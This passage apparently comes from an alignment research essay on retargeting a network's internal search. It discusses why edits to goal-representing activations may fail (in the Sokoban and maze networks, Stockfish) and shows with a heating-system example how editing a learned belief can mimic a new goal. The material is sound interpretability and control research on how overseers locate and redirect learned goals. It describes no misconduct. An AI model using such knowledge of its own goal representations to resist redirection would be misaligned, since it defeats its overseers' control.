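An experimenter may fail to retarget a search because they edited the wrong thing. *Searching for Search* points out that search algorithms are much more varied than the usual examples suggest, and that we have little idea which of them networks learn. Someone who looks for a list of plans with a score next to each could miss a process like the one in the Sokoban network, where the activations that represent a plan may also be its score.

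Even if the experimenter knows what to look for, the network may store it in several places. The maze network responded to cheese through more than the 11 channels the researchers had found. Storage in several layers may explain why patching a single layer never redirected the language model on the text grid. A network may also restore the original goal from its input after an edit, as the Sokoban agent restored its plan.

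The heuristics can also hide the effect of retargeting a search. Stockfish searches, but if someone changed only how it scores positions and left its endgame tables in place, it would still play to win whenever a table covered the position. An experimenter who didn't know about the tables might conclude that Stockfish has no search to retarget. Similarly, an edited network could pursue the new goal so clumsily that the edit looked like damage.

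For these reasons, a failed edit mainly counts against the idea that this particular activation holds the goal. It is stronger evidence about whether the proposal would work, because engineers can't use a search they are unable to find or redirect, even if it exists.

### Fitting data and choosing actions

In-context learners differ from the hypothesis most in what they evaluate. A regression learner scores rules by how well they fit past data, while a planner scores actions by what they would cause. Taufeeque and colleagues accept that transformers may be mesa-optimizing a regression loss but do not count this as agentic behaviour. In-context reinforcement learning is closer to planning, but researchers haven't yet replaced the reward in that setting.

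When a planner contains a regression learner, it matters which of the two an edit affects. Suppose a heating system learns from past data that x hours of heating bring a room to y = 10 + 2x degrees. Its goal is 20 degrees, so it heats for five hours. If someone changes the learned slope from 2 to 1, the system predicts 10 + x degrees, so it heats for ten hours and brings the room to 30.

The edit gave the system a false belief about heating and left its goal at 20 degrees, though the result could look like a new goal of 30. On a colder day, when the true rule is y = 4 + 2x, the edited system expects y = 4 + x, so it heats for 16 hours and reaches 36 degrees. A system with a goal of 30 that knew the true rule would have stopped after 13 hours.

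Editing the targets can imitate a new goal more closely. If every temperature that the learner fits is four degrees too high, the system heats for three hours on the first day and six on the second. The room reaches 16 degrees both times, as it would if 16 were the goal. This works because the goal and the data are both temperatures. Shifting the temperatures would not make the system weigh warmth against the cost of fuel, because its choices don't depend on cost.
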